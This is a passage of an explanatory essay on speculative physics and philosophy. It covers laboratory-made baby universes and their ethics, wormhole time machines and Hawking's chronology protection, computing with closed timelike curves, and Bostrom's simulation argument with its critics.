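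On the other side, *Quantum Transitions, Detailed Balance, Black Holes and Nothingness* (2023) compares the new universe only with the black hole that preceded it. By that comparison, entropy rises, so the second law is no obstacle. The two sides disagree about whether to count the entropy of the black hole or that of everything Alice could once see. Physicists have no agreed way to settle this because they have no accepted quantum theory of gravity.

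### Later attempts

Sakai and colleagues (2006), in *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?*, object that a small bubble would collapse almost at once, leaving practically no time to tunnel. They suggest starting instead with a magnetic monopole and adding mass until it inflates. A monopole is a very heavy hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and nobody has found one.

Rubakov (2013), in *Consistent NEC-violation*, drops the null energy condition instead. He considers an exotic field that begins in nearly flat, nearly empty space and builds up its own energy density inside a large sphere until the sphere inflates. This process would need neither a singularity nor tunnelling. It was impossible in his simplest model, but a more elaborate one gave a fairly detailed scenario, though the field may not exist.

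Recent work is mostly about whether baby universes form naturally. *Can we live in a baby universe* (2025) describes pockets of false vacuum that a slow phase transition leaves behind in the early universe, and argues that our universe could have begun as such a pocket. From outside, the pockets would look like black holes. *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) finds another natural source of baby universes, though its classical route to forming them still starts from a singularity.

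Lavrelashvili and Lehners (2026), in *Birth of Inflationary Universes via Wineglass Wormholes and their No-Boundary Relatives*, calculate how an inflating universe could tunnel out of flat space through a wormhole shaped like a wineglass. Earlier wormholes of this type produced universes that soon collapsed. Theirs ends at the wide rim of the glass, where the new universe starts and expands. The charge of either a magnetic field or a hypothetical axion field holds the stem open. As the charge falls to zero, the stem pinches off and leaves a universe that apparently came from nothing.

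*Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) makes a similar point about the older proposal: as the bubble's mass goes to zero, the parent universe seems to play no part in creating the new one. If so, it is unclear what a laboratory would contribute. The basic theory is also still in dispute. *Baby Universes in AdS3* (2025) finds baby universes in the quantum states it studies, but only as an exponentially small part of them, while *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025) rejects a test that supposedly ruled them out in a related setting. None of this recent work gives a method for making a universe.

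### What the makers could control

Even if someone succeeded in making a new universe, Linde could find hardly any use for it apart from waste disposal. The makers could not enter it, because it would be microscopic and extremely dense at first and later out of contact. They could not extract energy from it either, because energy is conserved. Inflation would also prevent them from leaving a written message, since it would stretch the writing so much that the inhabitants would live in a corner of one letter for billions of billions of years.

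Linde found one exception. Many theories allow several kinds of vacuum, each with its own particle masses and forces. By choosing the right temperature, pressure and external fields, the makers might select one and so write their message in the laws of physics. A long message would need a theory with a huge number of possible vacua, which string theory seems to have. Linde jokes that the odd ratios between particle masses in our own universe could be the work of a "physicist hacker".

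This only works if inflation starts at a fairly low energy density. At a high enough density, some regions always keep inflating, and they produce new regions with every possible kind of vacuum. But Linde also finds that the chance of making a universe is negligible except at temperatures approaching the Planck scale, and only in theories with strongly interacting or extremely heavy particles is it higher. These requirements conflict, so makers would probably have the least control over the laws of the universes that are easiest to make.

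### Whether universes could reproduce through intelligent life

If makers could pass on their own universe's physics to the universes they create, universes might evolve. The cosmologist Edward Harrison proposed this in 1995, suggesting that our universe suits life because intelligent beings in an earlier one made it that way. ProSocial World (2016) quotes his idea that the goal of evolving intelligence might be "the creation of universes that foster intelligence".

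The main objection to Harrison's explanation is that universes would form naturally far faster than laboratories could make them. In many models, inflation goes on for ever in some places and keeps producing new universes, which multiply on time scales as short as 10⁻³⁷ seconds, while a civilisation takes billions of years to develop. Guth wrote in 1997 that laboratories therefore appear to have no chance of competing, though he added that each artificial universe could start an endless series of its own. If he is right, nearly all universes are natural, and Harrison's explanation would rarely be correct.

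*Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity* (Crane, 1994) builds on the physicist Lee Smolin's idea that every black hole produces a new universe with slightly different physical constants. Universes that make many black holes would then have the most descendants. Crane adds that successful civilisations will make black holes too, first as experiments and later as power stations, since a small black hole turns matter into radiation. He imagines making one by firing gamma-ray lasers inward from a sphere the size of a small asteroid. Over many generations, universes that produce such civilisations would become the most common.

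This works only if a new universe inherits its constants from its parent. But information apparently cannot pass through a black hole into a new universe, and without inheritance there is no selection. Crane admits that quantum gravity is not advanced enough to support the idea.

### Whether anyone should make one

ProSocial World presents new universes as a refuge for intelligent life once our universe is no longer habitable. According to Linde, though, nobody could move there and no records would survive the trip. Making one could still leave a legacy, since life might go on there after it has ended here. People who think existence is good on the whole could see that as an enormous benefit.

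Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks making a universe in a laboratory would be a catastrophe. He argues in *Lab Universes Creating Infinite Suffering* that a successful seed could set off endless inflation and produce infinitely many universes. Because random quantum events set the starting conditions in each, anything with some chance of happening in one would happen infinitely often across them all, including torture and the Holocaust. The makers could do nothing to help the victims. He also suspects that people with comfortable lives would underrate how bad extreme pain is, and might go ahead because the project sounded exciting. When he asked about 100 people online, 37 favoured making such universes and 62 did not, though he says the survey needs repeating.

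The same reasoning implies infinitely many happy lives, so by itself it does not show that the result would be bad. Tomasik therefore adds moral principles, such as the view that creating a miserable life is a greater wrong than failing to create a happy one. Someone who rejects those principles has to compare two infinite totals, which is impossible with ordinary arithmetic.

Carl Shulman, whom Tomasik quotes, doubts that making universes would change anything that matters. He argues that if infinitely many already exist, there is infinite suffering and happiness whatever we do. At most we could alter the proportions, and new universes wouldn't do even that on some ways of measuring them. Tomasik replies that adding universes to an infinite collection still seems to make more of them, but he says he might change his mind if the idea of counting universes turned out to be confused. If the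 number of universes is finite, Shulman's objection fails and the suffering in new ones clearly counts.

Eduardo Guendelman, one of the physicists behind the original proposal, compares the makers of a universe to parents, who have children knowing that the children will feel pain as well as joy. But parents can comfort a child or call a doctor, whereas the makers would lose contact with their universe almost immediately and would never learn whether anyone lived there. Sakai agrees that society should worry about the ethics eventually, but he thinks it can wait because any experiment is decades away. That may be reasonable for physicists doing calculations today, but society would have to settle the moral question before the first attempt, because nobody could undo it.

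## Wormholes, time loops and changing the past

Changing the past would require a route into it, and general relativity does not clearly forbid one. In that theory, nothing can overtake a nearby ray of light, but matter and energy bend spacetime, and enough bending could in principle make a path loop back to its own start. Physicists call such a path a closed timelike curve. A traveller following it would arrive in their own past, even though their watch would run forward the whole way.

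Several solutions of Einstein's equations contain these curves. Kurt Gödel found one in 1949 in which the whole universe rotates, and in 1974 Frank Tipler found another around an infinitely long, rapidly spinning cylinder. In 1991 J. Richard Gott proposed using two infinitely long cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of very dense energy, that pass each other at nearly the speed of light. None of these is a practical plan. *Gott time machines cannot exist in an open (2+1)-dimensional universe*, by Carroll, Farhi and Guth, shows that Gott's idea fails in a simplified open universe with two dimensions of space. According to *Constructing Time Machines*, such a universe has too little energy to create the loop, and a closed one would collapse before the loop could form.

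### Turning a wormhole into a time machine

Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever proposed the best-known design for a time machine in 1988. It uses a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel through spacetime whose two mouths can be very far apart in ordinary space even if the tunnel is only a few metres long. *From wormhole to time machine* (Visser, 1992) divides the work into three steps: get a wormhole, make the clock at one mouth lag behind the clock at the other, and bring the mouths close together.

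The lag comes from time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. If one mouth stays at home while the other travels at speed v for a time t, measured at home, the gap between their clocks is

T = t · (1 − √(1 − v²/c²))

Suppose the travelling mouth leaves in 2100, flies out and back at 80% of the speed of light, and returns in 2110. At that speed its clock runs at 0.6 times the normal rate, so it has advanced only six years and reads 2106. Seen through the wormhole, the clocks at the two mouths still agree. Someone who steps into the returned mouth in 2110 therefore steps out of the home mouth in 2106, and can wait four years and watch themselves go in.

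The loop forms before the mouth gets home, once the gap in years exceeds the distance between the mouths in light years. A traveller who has gone back through the tunnel can then cross ordinary space in time to meet themselves. Here this happens after six years and eight months, when both figures are about 2.7. A traveller who enters the moving mouth at that moment comes out at home in 2104, the earliest date anyone can reach using the loop. No time machine of this kind can take anyone back to before its construction began.

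Any lag can produce a time loop if the mouths end up close enough together, so neither mouth has to travel near the speed of light. A mouth that circled for a year at 30 km per second, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, would lag by 0.16 seconds. A loop would form when it came within about 47,000 km of the other mouth.

### The need for negative energy

Getting a wormhole is much harder than moving one. In *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992), Hawking showed that making a wormhole in a limited region that had none before would warp spacetime so much that time loops would appear anyway. Visser suggests that even an arbitrarily advanced civilisation might have to look for wormholes left over from the beginning of the universe.

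A wormhole would also collapse before anything could get through, unless matter with negative energy held it open by repulsive gravity. Quantum theory allows some negative energy. For example, two metal plates placed very close together suppress some of the small fluctuations in the fields of empty space, which lowers the energy between the plates below zero. But Thorne (2009) explains in *Is time travel allowed?* that the larger the region, the less negative its energy can be. He guessed that these limits would still allow open wormholes, though he said he could well be wrong.

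Later work suggests that guess was too hopeful about time machines. This work relies on the achronal averaged null energy condition, which applies to light rays that are the fastest possible route between any two points on their path. Under this condition, the energy density along the whole of such a ray cannot add up to less than zero. *Local Expansion Mechanisms for Quantum-Scale Wormholes* (2025) reports that no violation is known and that the condition is enough to exclude time machines made from wormholes.

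*How traversable is a traversable wormhole?* (2026) says that theory now rules out short wormholes, which would get a traveller to the other mouth sooner than light travelling outside. Long wormholes, which are slower than the outside route, remain theoretically possible, and some designs are big enough for a person. But turning a long wormhole into a time machine would break the energy rule before a loop could form. A loop requires the trip through the tunnel to be faster than light travelling outside, so the long wormhole would first have to become a short one. The argument is strong but not final, because nobody has proved the rule in general and the calculations use semiclassical gravity, which treats matter as quantum and spacetime as classical.

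### Chronology protection

Hawking's chronology protection conjecture is that the laws of physics always prevent closed timelike curves from appearing. He argued that they would do so even if a civilisation had unlimited negative energy. Just before a wormhole becomes a time machine, something moving at the speed of light can go through it, come out earlier, and cross ordinary space to arrive almost exactly when it left. Vacuum fluctuations will make this trip even if nothing else does. They add to themselves and gain energy on every circuit, until their gravity presumably destroys the time machine.

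Thorne and Sung-Won Kim had already calculated this effect and at first thought a wormhole could survive it. They expected quantum gravity to stop the build-up about 10⁻⁴³ seconds before the traveller reached the loop, by the traveller's own clock. For a machine a metre across, spacetime would by then be distorted by only about one part in 10³⁵, far too little to measure. Hawking replied that the cut-off shouldn't depend on whose clock one uses. If it is set by a quantity all observers agree on, the build-up continues until the distortion is of order one, which would completely change the spacetime and probably block the traveller's way.

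Other physicists then found special quantum states in which the energy stays finite all the way to the edge of the region containing time loops. But Kay, Radzikowski and Wald (1996), in *Quantum Field Theory on Spacetimes with a Compactly Generated Cauchy Horizon*, proved that for any time machine built within a finite region, the energy is infinite or undefined at some points on that edge, even if it stays finite on the way there.

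The theorem shows that semiclassical gravity breaks down just where a time machine would start to work, so determining whether time machines are possible requires a full theory of quantum gravity. *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) still describes the situation this way. Thorne expects such a theory to support Hawking. In 2000 Hawking tentatively estimated the chance of successfully travelling back in time through a wormhole at one in 10⁶⁰.

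Hawking also cited the absence of "hordes of tourists from the future" as experimental evidence against time travel. This is weak evidence at best, because by his own argument tourists could not visit a time before someone started building the time machine.

Some recent solutions need no negative energy. *Closed Timelike Curves from a Vacuum Traveling Wave* (2026) describes a spacetime that starts out smooth and develops time loops without exotic matter. Hawking proved that a time machine built in a finite region of an open universe needs negative energy, but his proof does not apply here because the light rays that form the edge of the loop region do not all trace back to a finite region. For the same reason, we can infer little from this solution about what a civilisation could build. *Optical time travel* (2026) proposes a laboratory analogue in which light on a closed path gains energy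 with each circuit. This could test Hawking's reasoning about amplification, but it would not test gravity.

### Whether a loop would let anyone change the past

Even a working time machine might be useless for correcting mistakes. Igor Novikov and his collaborators proposed in the 1980s that events on a time loop must be consistent with one another, as *Closed timelike curves in PT-symmetric wormholes* (2025) explains. Suppose a woman enters the wormhole in 2110, comes out in 2106 and decides to stop her younger self from going in. She did go in, so she will fail. She may arrive too late, or her warning may make her younger self curious enough to enter. The principle requires only that a history obey the laws of physics all the way round the loop, so no special force holds her back. She can help to cause past events but cannot change them, because she was always part of them.

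Visser calls this the "Novikov Consistency Conspiracy" and would be surprised if such a mild rule were enough. He thinks that if time loops are physically possible at all, physics might need to be completely rewritten, perhaps with histories that branch and merge.

It is also possible to describe devices for which no single history is consistent. Imagine a device that receives one bit from the future, flips it and sends it back as the bit that it received. If the bit is 0 it must be 1, and if it is 1 it must be 0. In 1991 David Deutsch proposed that the loop only has to preserve the bit's quantum state, which can be a mixture of 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the bit is 1, then flipping it must leave p unchanged:

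p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2

The grandfather paradox has the same solution. You are born with probability 1/2, and if you are born you go back and kill your grandfather, so you are born with probability 1/2. Deutsch's rule always allows a consistent answer, because every quantum process leaves at least one state unchanged. Deutsch interprets the mixture as parallel worlds, in which the killer arrives in a different history from the one they left, so on this reading too, nobody erases the events they remember.

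Deutsch loops require a change to quantum mechanics. *Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves* points out that anything interacting with one evolves nonlinearly, whereas ordinary quantum theory is strictly linear.

### Computing with a time loop

If the laws of nature require time loops to be consistent, a computer could use one to find an answer without searching for it. Suppose a lock has a thousand combinations, and a machine receives a number from the future and tries it. If the lock opens, the machine sends the same number back in time. Otherwise it adds one, returning to 0 after 999, and sends the result. The only consistent possibility is that the machine receives the correct combination at the start. The same method would work on a lock with a hundred-digit combination.

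Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, showed that under Deutsch's rule a computer with a time loop could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is deciding whether White can force a win at Go on an n × n board within n² moves.

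In their construction, the loop carries a snapshot of a long computation and one extra bit for the answer. Each pass advances the snapshot by one step. When the computation finishes, the machine writes the result into the extra bit and starts over. The only state this process leaves unchanged is an equal mixture of all the snapshots in the run, every one with the correct answer attached. The user reads the bit after one pass.

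A loop gives no more power than this, because an ordinary computer with that much memory could compute the consistent state, given enough time. Quantum computers with access to a loop would be no more powerful than classical ones. The result also depends on allowing a loop to contain a mixture of histories. If each loop had to contain one definite history, its power would apparently fall to the smaller class NP, roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check.

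This could help a civilisation with a finite supply of energy far more than waiting for a colder universe would, since a short computation would replace an exponentially long one. But the civilisation would still need somewhere to store the data.

### A universe that begins in a loop

Gott and Li (1997) use a time loop to explain the origin of the universe. In *Can the Universe Create Itself?*, they suggest that the universe had no first moment because its earliest period was a loop. They compare asking for the earliest event to asking for the easternmost point on Earth, since one can always go further east.

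Their scenario builds on the tunnelling proposal by Farhi, Guth and Guven for making a universe in a laboratory. An inflating false vacuum produces an infinite number of ordinary universes. In some of these, natural events or advanced civilisations create small bubbles of false vacuum, and a few bubbles tunnel and become baby universes. One of these baby universes is the original inflating region, which therefore contains time loops. If civilisations made that bubble, they would have helped cause their own universe, though under Novikov's principle they could not have decided otherwise. The loops ended long ago, so nobody could travel back into them today.

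Gott and Li found quantum states for simple spacetimes with time loops in which the vacuum energy stays finite, contrary to what Hawking expected. This removes one objection to such loops, but Kay and colleagues had shown in closely related cases that the theory can still fail at the edge of the region containing the loops. Gott and Li also argue that with infinitely many baby universes, a connection back to the beginning should eventually occur as long as its probability is not exactly zero. Whether it is zero depends on quantum gravity, so having infinitely many universes does little to settle whether such a connection would occur.

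### Faster-than-light travel as a hazard

Some writers on the far future count faster-than-light travel as a galactic existential risk, a danger that could destroy a spacefaring civilisation of any size. They worry that it could violate causality and that an attacker could arrive before any warning.

Suppose a ship can jump instantly to a planet ten light years away. There it accelerates to half the speed of light, heading away from Earth, and then jumps instantly home. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and the second jump is instant as measured by the moving ship. By Earth's clocks, the ship gets back about five years before it left. Hawking points out more generally that anyone who can travel faster than light in this way can also travel into the past.

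A single faster-than-light trip does not create a time loop, however. *The Warp Drive* (2025) notes that the original warp drive, a bubble of distorted space that carries a ship faster than light, allows no such loops (closed timelike curves), though slightly modified versions do. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) explains that two suitably arranged bubbles can create a loop.

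Even then, none of the theories above predicts that a loop would destroy a galaxy. If Hawking is right, the machine fails as it switches on, and the known calculations concern damage to the machine and the spacetime around it. If Novikov or Deutsch is right, events remain consistent. Unknown physics might be more dangerous, but that is true of many experiments and gives no particular reason to fear this one.

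A surprise attack is the more coherent worry, since a ship that outran light would arrive before anyone could see it coming, but the known designs seem poorly suited to this. A civilisation that makes a wormhole at home has to carry the far mouth to its destination slower than light. A warp bubble that outruns light has a front edge that no signal from the ship can reach, so the crew cannot create or steer it on demand, and someone has to prepare the route in advance. In both cases, the target could have years of warning before the first fast trip. Both designs also need negative energy, and the recent results on wormholes make such shortcuts look even less likely than they did in 1988.

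## Ancestor simulations and the argument that we may be in one

A civilisation could re-create its past in a computer. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) asked what would follow if civilisations like ours often went on to do this. With enough of these ancestor simulations, most people with experiences like ours would be simulated, and it would be odd to feel sure that we are not. Bostrom did not conclude that we live in a simulation, although people often think he did.

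### What a simulated history would cost

Like Dyson, Bostrom assumes that minds do not need any particular material, a view philosophers call substrate-independence. His argument needs only a modest version, that a computer would have experiences if it copied the structure of a human brain finely enough, perhaps down to single synapses. A program that only behaved like a person might not. He says this modest version is quite widely accepted. If it is false, nobody could be a simulated person, and the argument fails.

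The computing power needed to simulate human history depends mainly on how much is needed to simulate each brain. One estimate scales up from a piece of the retina whose function engineers have already reproduced, and gives 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Simulating sensory input adds almost nothing, since the senses deliver only about 10⁸ bits per second. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations.

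That total looks slightly low. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, the same brain estimates give 1.6 × 10³⁴ to 1.6 × 10³⁷ operations. The error hardly matters, because he cites an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Every second, that computer could run a billion complete human histories at 10³³ operations each, a million at 10³⁶, or about 60,000 at 1.6 × 10³⁷.

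Heat might slow such a machine down a great deal. If it had the surface area of the Earth, ran at 300 K and erased one bit per operation, Landauer's limit implies that it could radiate away the heat of only about 8 × 10³⁷ operations per second. This is far below 10⁴², but it is still enough to simulate five human histories per second at the highest estimate above of the operations needed. Reversible computing or larger radiators would allow more, and a mature civilisation could build many such machines and run them for millions of years.

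All these figures leave out the world around the simulated people. Bostrom agrees that nobody could simulate a whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics, but an ancestor simulation needs only enough detail to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant galaxies in highly compressed form. When someone looks through an electron microscope, the program can generate what they see at that moment. It may have to simulate computers in more detail, down to individual logic elements, because users can check that the hidden parts work. If someone notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's memories, or go back a few seconds and try again.

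### How the three alternatives follow

Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches technological maturity. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that get there, f_I the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. For every H original people, there are then f_P · f_I · N · H simulated ones. H cancels, and the fraction of all people who are simulated is

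f_sim = (f_P · f_I · N) / (f_P · f_I · N + 1)

Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand reaches maturity, and that only one in a thousand of those takes any interest in simulating its past. If each interested civilisation runs a billion histories, which at 10³⁶ operations each would take Bostrom's planetary computer less than 17 minutes, the product is 1,000. The simulated fraction is then 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. To bring it down to half, the chance that a civilisation both reaches maturity and runs simulations would have to be as low as one in a billion. Bostrom concludes that at least one of the following must be true:

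- Almost no civilisations at our level reach technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

A civilisation that fails to reach maturity need not die out soon, because it could also stagnate or collapse. Among mature civilisations, a lack of interest in ancestor simulations would have to be almost universal, since one rich enthusiast could simulate more people than had ever lived. Either nearly every civilisation would have to ban these simulations and enforce the ban, perhaps because it thinks them cruel, or nearly everyone would have to stop wanting to run them.

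The formula does not determine which of these is true. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly between them. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a later paper in which Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a probability on the order of 20%. If the argument works, it rules out a combination of beliefs that many people find natural: that our descendants will probably run huge numbers of ancestor simulations, and that we are certainly not in one.

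### From a fraction to a probability

Bostrom needs an extra assumption to get from the claim that most people are simulated to the conclusion that you probably are. This assumption, which he calls a bland indifference principle, is that if a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should be x.

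Bostrom defends this with an example from genetics. If 60% of people carried a certain sequence in their junk DNA, and it had no effect anyone could notice without a test, then someone who had not taken the test should be 60% confident that they carried it. This would hold even though the carriers have different personalities and memories, as long as those differences are unrelated to the sequence. Bostrom thinks the same reasoning applies to being simulated.

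Bostrom's indifference principle is weaker than the one behind the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in history means the human race will probably not last very long. In the doomsday argument, we reason as if we were a random sample of everyone who will ever live, although we know which century we are in. Bostrom calls for indifference only where we have no relevant information.

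### A mistake in the formula

The formula contained an error that went unnoticed for years. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, explain that the formula uses the same average population for civilisations that go on to run simulations and those that don't. But only the histories of civilisations that reach maturity get simulated, and those histories might be unusually short.

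In a hypothetical case with ten civilisations, nine reach maturity after 100 billion people have lived in each, and each of the nine then simulates its own history a thousand times. The tenth never reaches maturity but lasts so long that 10¹⁸ people live in it. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 99.9%, but there are 9 × 10¹⁴ simulated people and slightly more than 10¹⁸ real ones, so fewer than one person in a thousand is simulated. All three of Bostrom's alternatives are false in this case, because most civilisations reach maturity, all of those run simulations, and almost nobody lives in one.

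Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two ways to repair the argument, either of which would be enough. One is to assume that civilisations without simulations do not have astronomically larger populations than those with them. They show that the conclusion still follows if the populations are at most a million times larger and the simulating civilisations run enough histories. If the simulating civilisations had 100 billion people each, a civilisation that never ran simulations would need more than 10¹⁷ people to exceed that limit. With 20 billion people alive at a time, this would take about 100 million years, which seems ample time either to die out or to develop the technology. The number of simulations also matters. If the nine civilisations in the example ran a billion histories each, 99.9% of people would be simulated after all.

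The other repair is to count only people at our own point in history. One way to do this is to rank everyone by how close their birth was to the invention of the first processor to run at one megahertz. Each history contains at most one person with rank one billion, however long it lasts. If the tenth civilisation also built such a processor, the example has ten real people with that rank and 9,000 simulated ones. Someone who knows they have that rank should therefore be 99.9% confident that they are simulated, even though most people in the example are real.

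*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* claims that both repaired versions still contain serious errors, found while trying to write them out in formal logic. It offers corrected proofs but finds the results much less impressive, partly because phrases such as "close to zero" had hidden how much depends on the numbers. The original formula has the same problem. If interested civilisations ran only a thousand histories each, and the chance of becoming such a civilisation were one in a thousand, half of all people would be real, yet many readers would not call one in a thousand practically zero. Bostrom's alternatives are striking only if the number of simulations is enormous.

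### Whether indifference is justified

Critics have objected more to the step from the fraction to one's own case than to the arithmetic. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Weatherson considers five readings of the general principle Bostrom seems to rely on and argues that none of them supports Bostrom's conclusion.

Weatherson's main example is a woman who spent last night drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and then stubbed her toe. He invents the word "suman" for any human who has had such an evening and any simulated person who has not. Because almost nobody has had such an evening, nearly all simulated people are sumans and almost no humans are. So if 90% of people are simulated, about 90% are sumans.

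The woman does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman either. If indifference applied to both questions, she should be 90% confident that she is simulated and 90% confident that she is a suman. But a simulated person is a suman only if they have never had such an evening. She would therefore have to be at least 80% confident that last night never happened, even though she remembers it clearly.

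Indifference therefore cannot apply to every property we are unsure we have. The obvious reply is that "suman" is an artificial category, and that the woman's memory of her evening is plainly relevant to it. Weatherson answers that no purely formal test can separate "suman" from "human", because one can just as easily define a human in terms of sumans. He adds that we should expect evidence to bear on natural categories in particular. We have a lot of evidence about whether emeralds are green, for example, and he asks why all our evidence should be irrelevant to whether we are human.

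On some theories of knowledge, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone whose computer gives them the experience of seeing one, even if the two experiences feel exactly alike. If these theories are right, a real human's evidence may rule out being simulated, although a simulated person would feel just as sure of being real. Bostrom replied to both objections in *The simulation argument* (2005). According to Birch, a later critic, Bostrom agreed that indifference is reasonable only as a starting point, before we take our own evidence into account.

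Weatherson concludes only that someone who is confident of being human has broken no rule of reasoning, not that we should be confident of it. But if 99.9% of people were simulated and everyone were confident of being human, nearly everyone would be wrong. Bostrom makes this point by noting that if everyone bet on being simulated, almost everyone would win. This is a strong practical reason to accept the indifference principle in a world that we know to be full of simulations, although the "suman" example shows that the principle needs a restriction that nobody has stated precisely.

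### Whether simulated people could trust the evidence

Another objection is that the argument undermines the evidence it starts from. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, points out that Bostrom needs us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computation, or he could not show that large numbers of simulations are possible. But he also needs us to lack good evidence about our own bodies, because if my evidence shows that I have two physical human hands, I am not simulated, and indifference no longer applies. It is strange to trust our evidence about computation while doubting our evidence about our bodies.

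If Bostrom gave up his confidence about computation, he could say that either we are simulated, or our evidence is reliable and one of his three alternatives holds. Birch agrees that this is interesting but denies that it gives us any particular reason to think we are simulated. In his junk DNA example, if you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence but also learn that only non-carriers reliably get the true figure, it is no longer clear that you should be at least 60% confident of carrying it, because if you are a carrier, the real number could be anything. Similarly, a simulated person's figures for computing power might be false.

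One might answer that a simulated computer must run on a real one at least as powerful, so the computers we see set a minimum for computing power outside the simulation. Birch replies that simulators could give one observer the impression of powerful computers without simulating any. Bostrom's partial answer is that one-person simulations would have to outnumber full ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one for most simulated people to live in them. But nobody could know how common one-person simulations are without knowing something about the simulators.

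The best defence is probably that simulators who want to study or relive their own past have a reason to copy their own physics, so the people inside would learn roughly the right limits on computing. Birch sees no reason to assume that simulators would be so honest. He is right that the argument needs this assumption, and Bostrom's 2003 paper does not defend it. The assumption seems reasonable for simulations of the simulators' own history, but much less so for simulations in general.

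The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends a version of the argument in his book *Reality+* (2022), would reject Birch's example of the hands. Chalmers holds that the objects in a simulation are real, though ultimately made of bits. If so, a simulated woman who believes she has hands is correct, and she can trust most of her ordinary beliefs without first settling whether she is simulated. This removes much of the strangeness Birch complains of. But she still would not know whether the physics outside the simulation resembles the physics she knows, so the harder half of Birch's objection remains.

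### How likely it is that we are simulated

Chalmers also states the argument more generally than Bostrom does. Either we are probably simulated, or there is a "sim blocker", something that prevents simulated people like us from greatly outnumbering real ones. A blocker could be that computers cannot be conscious, that realistic simulations take too much computing power, that few civilisations survive long enough to run any, or that few choose to. Bostrom tries to rule out the first two, whereas Chalmers leaves them all open to debate. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that conscious simulations of people like us are feasible, and a 50% chance that, if they are, civilisations will make enough of them to greatly outnumber real people. That person should think there is about a 25% chance that we are simulated.

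Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, reached a figure just below 50% by a similar route. He was responding to claims such as Elon Musk's that the odds against our living in "base reality", the one world that is not a simulation, are a billion to one. Such claims count the simulated worlds and forget that there may be none. Kipping therefore compares a hypothesis on which civilisations run conscious simulations with one on which they never do, and gives each a probability of one half. If there are no simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If there are N of them, our chance of being in base reality is 1/(N + 1). Averaging the two gives

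P(base reality) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With a million simulations, this is 50.00005%. However large N becomes, the probability that we are simulated never quite reaches one half.

The limit of one half comes entirely from starting with even odds. If the chance that anyone runs simulations is q, the chance that we are in one is q · N/(N + 1), which is practically q when N is large. Starting with q at 90% therefore gives a result close to 90%, and dividing the odds evenly among three alternatives, as Bostrom does, gives about a third. Kipping notes that even odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis, because that hypothesis is much more complicated. His calculation is a good answer to Musk, but it does not conflict with Bostrom, who never said that we are nearly certain to be in a simulation.

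The same calculation assumes that our existence is equally likely on both hypotheses. Some philosophers disagree and think that any observer's existence is evidence for theories with more observers. On their rule, the huge number of simulated people would count in favour of simulations, and the odds would no longer be even. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule is correct.

Bostrom and Kipping both think that the odds that we are simulated would rise sharply if we began running ancestor simulations ourselves. We would then know that a civilisation can reach that stage and want to run them, which would rule out the hypothesis that none ever does. Kipping finds that we would then almost certainly be simulated.

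Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, warns against assuming this too easily, and Kipping's own model shows why. Suppose the original civilisation runs 1,000 simulations, but only one simulation in 100,000 ever runs its own, perhaps because the original computers lack the capacity. For each original civilisation, there would then be on average only about 0.01 simulated civilisations that run simulations. A civilisation that found itself running them would be about 99% likely to be the original. Kipping's conclusion holds if simulations usually lead to many further simulations, so we would learn little from the discovery until we knew how often that happens.

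### Whether physics rules it out

In 2025, two papers by physicists claimed to show that the universe is not a simulation. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) calculated the energy needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that would still agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos. Higher-energy neutrinos probe finer detail, so these observations limit how coarse the simulation can be. He used Landauer's limit and the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region according to its surface area. In every case, he found that the energy or power needed was either incompatible with physics or astronomically large. Even a black hole used as a computer could not run the low-resolution Earth in real time.

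Vazza assumes that the simulators' universe has the same physical properties as ours, and he accepts that a very different universe could produce some version of this one. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, objects that Vazza knows nothing about physics unlike our own. That is true, but it exposes Bostrom's defenders to Birch's objection. Bostrom's estimates of future computing power also come from our physics, so a defender who assumes different physics to escape Vazza can no longer rely on them.

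A better reply is that Vazza calculated the energy for the wrong kind of simulation. Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere with the size and mass of the Earth can hold at most about 10⁷⁵ bits. Erasing that many bits once at 3 K would take more energy than the mass of 100,000 Suns contains. Bostrom's estimate for the whole of human thought is much smaller, at most 10³⁶ operations, because he simulates brains and fills in everything else only when somebody looks. His simulation would need to produce a believable reading on a neutrino detector without computing the neutrino.

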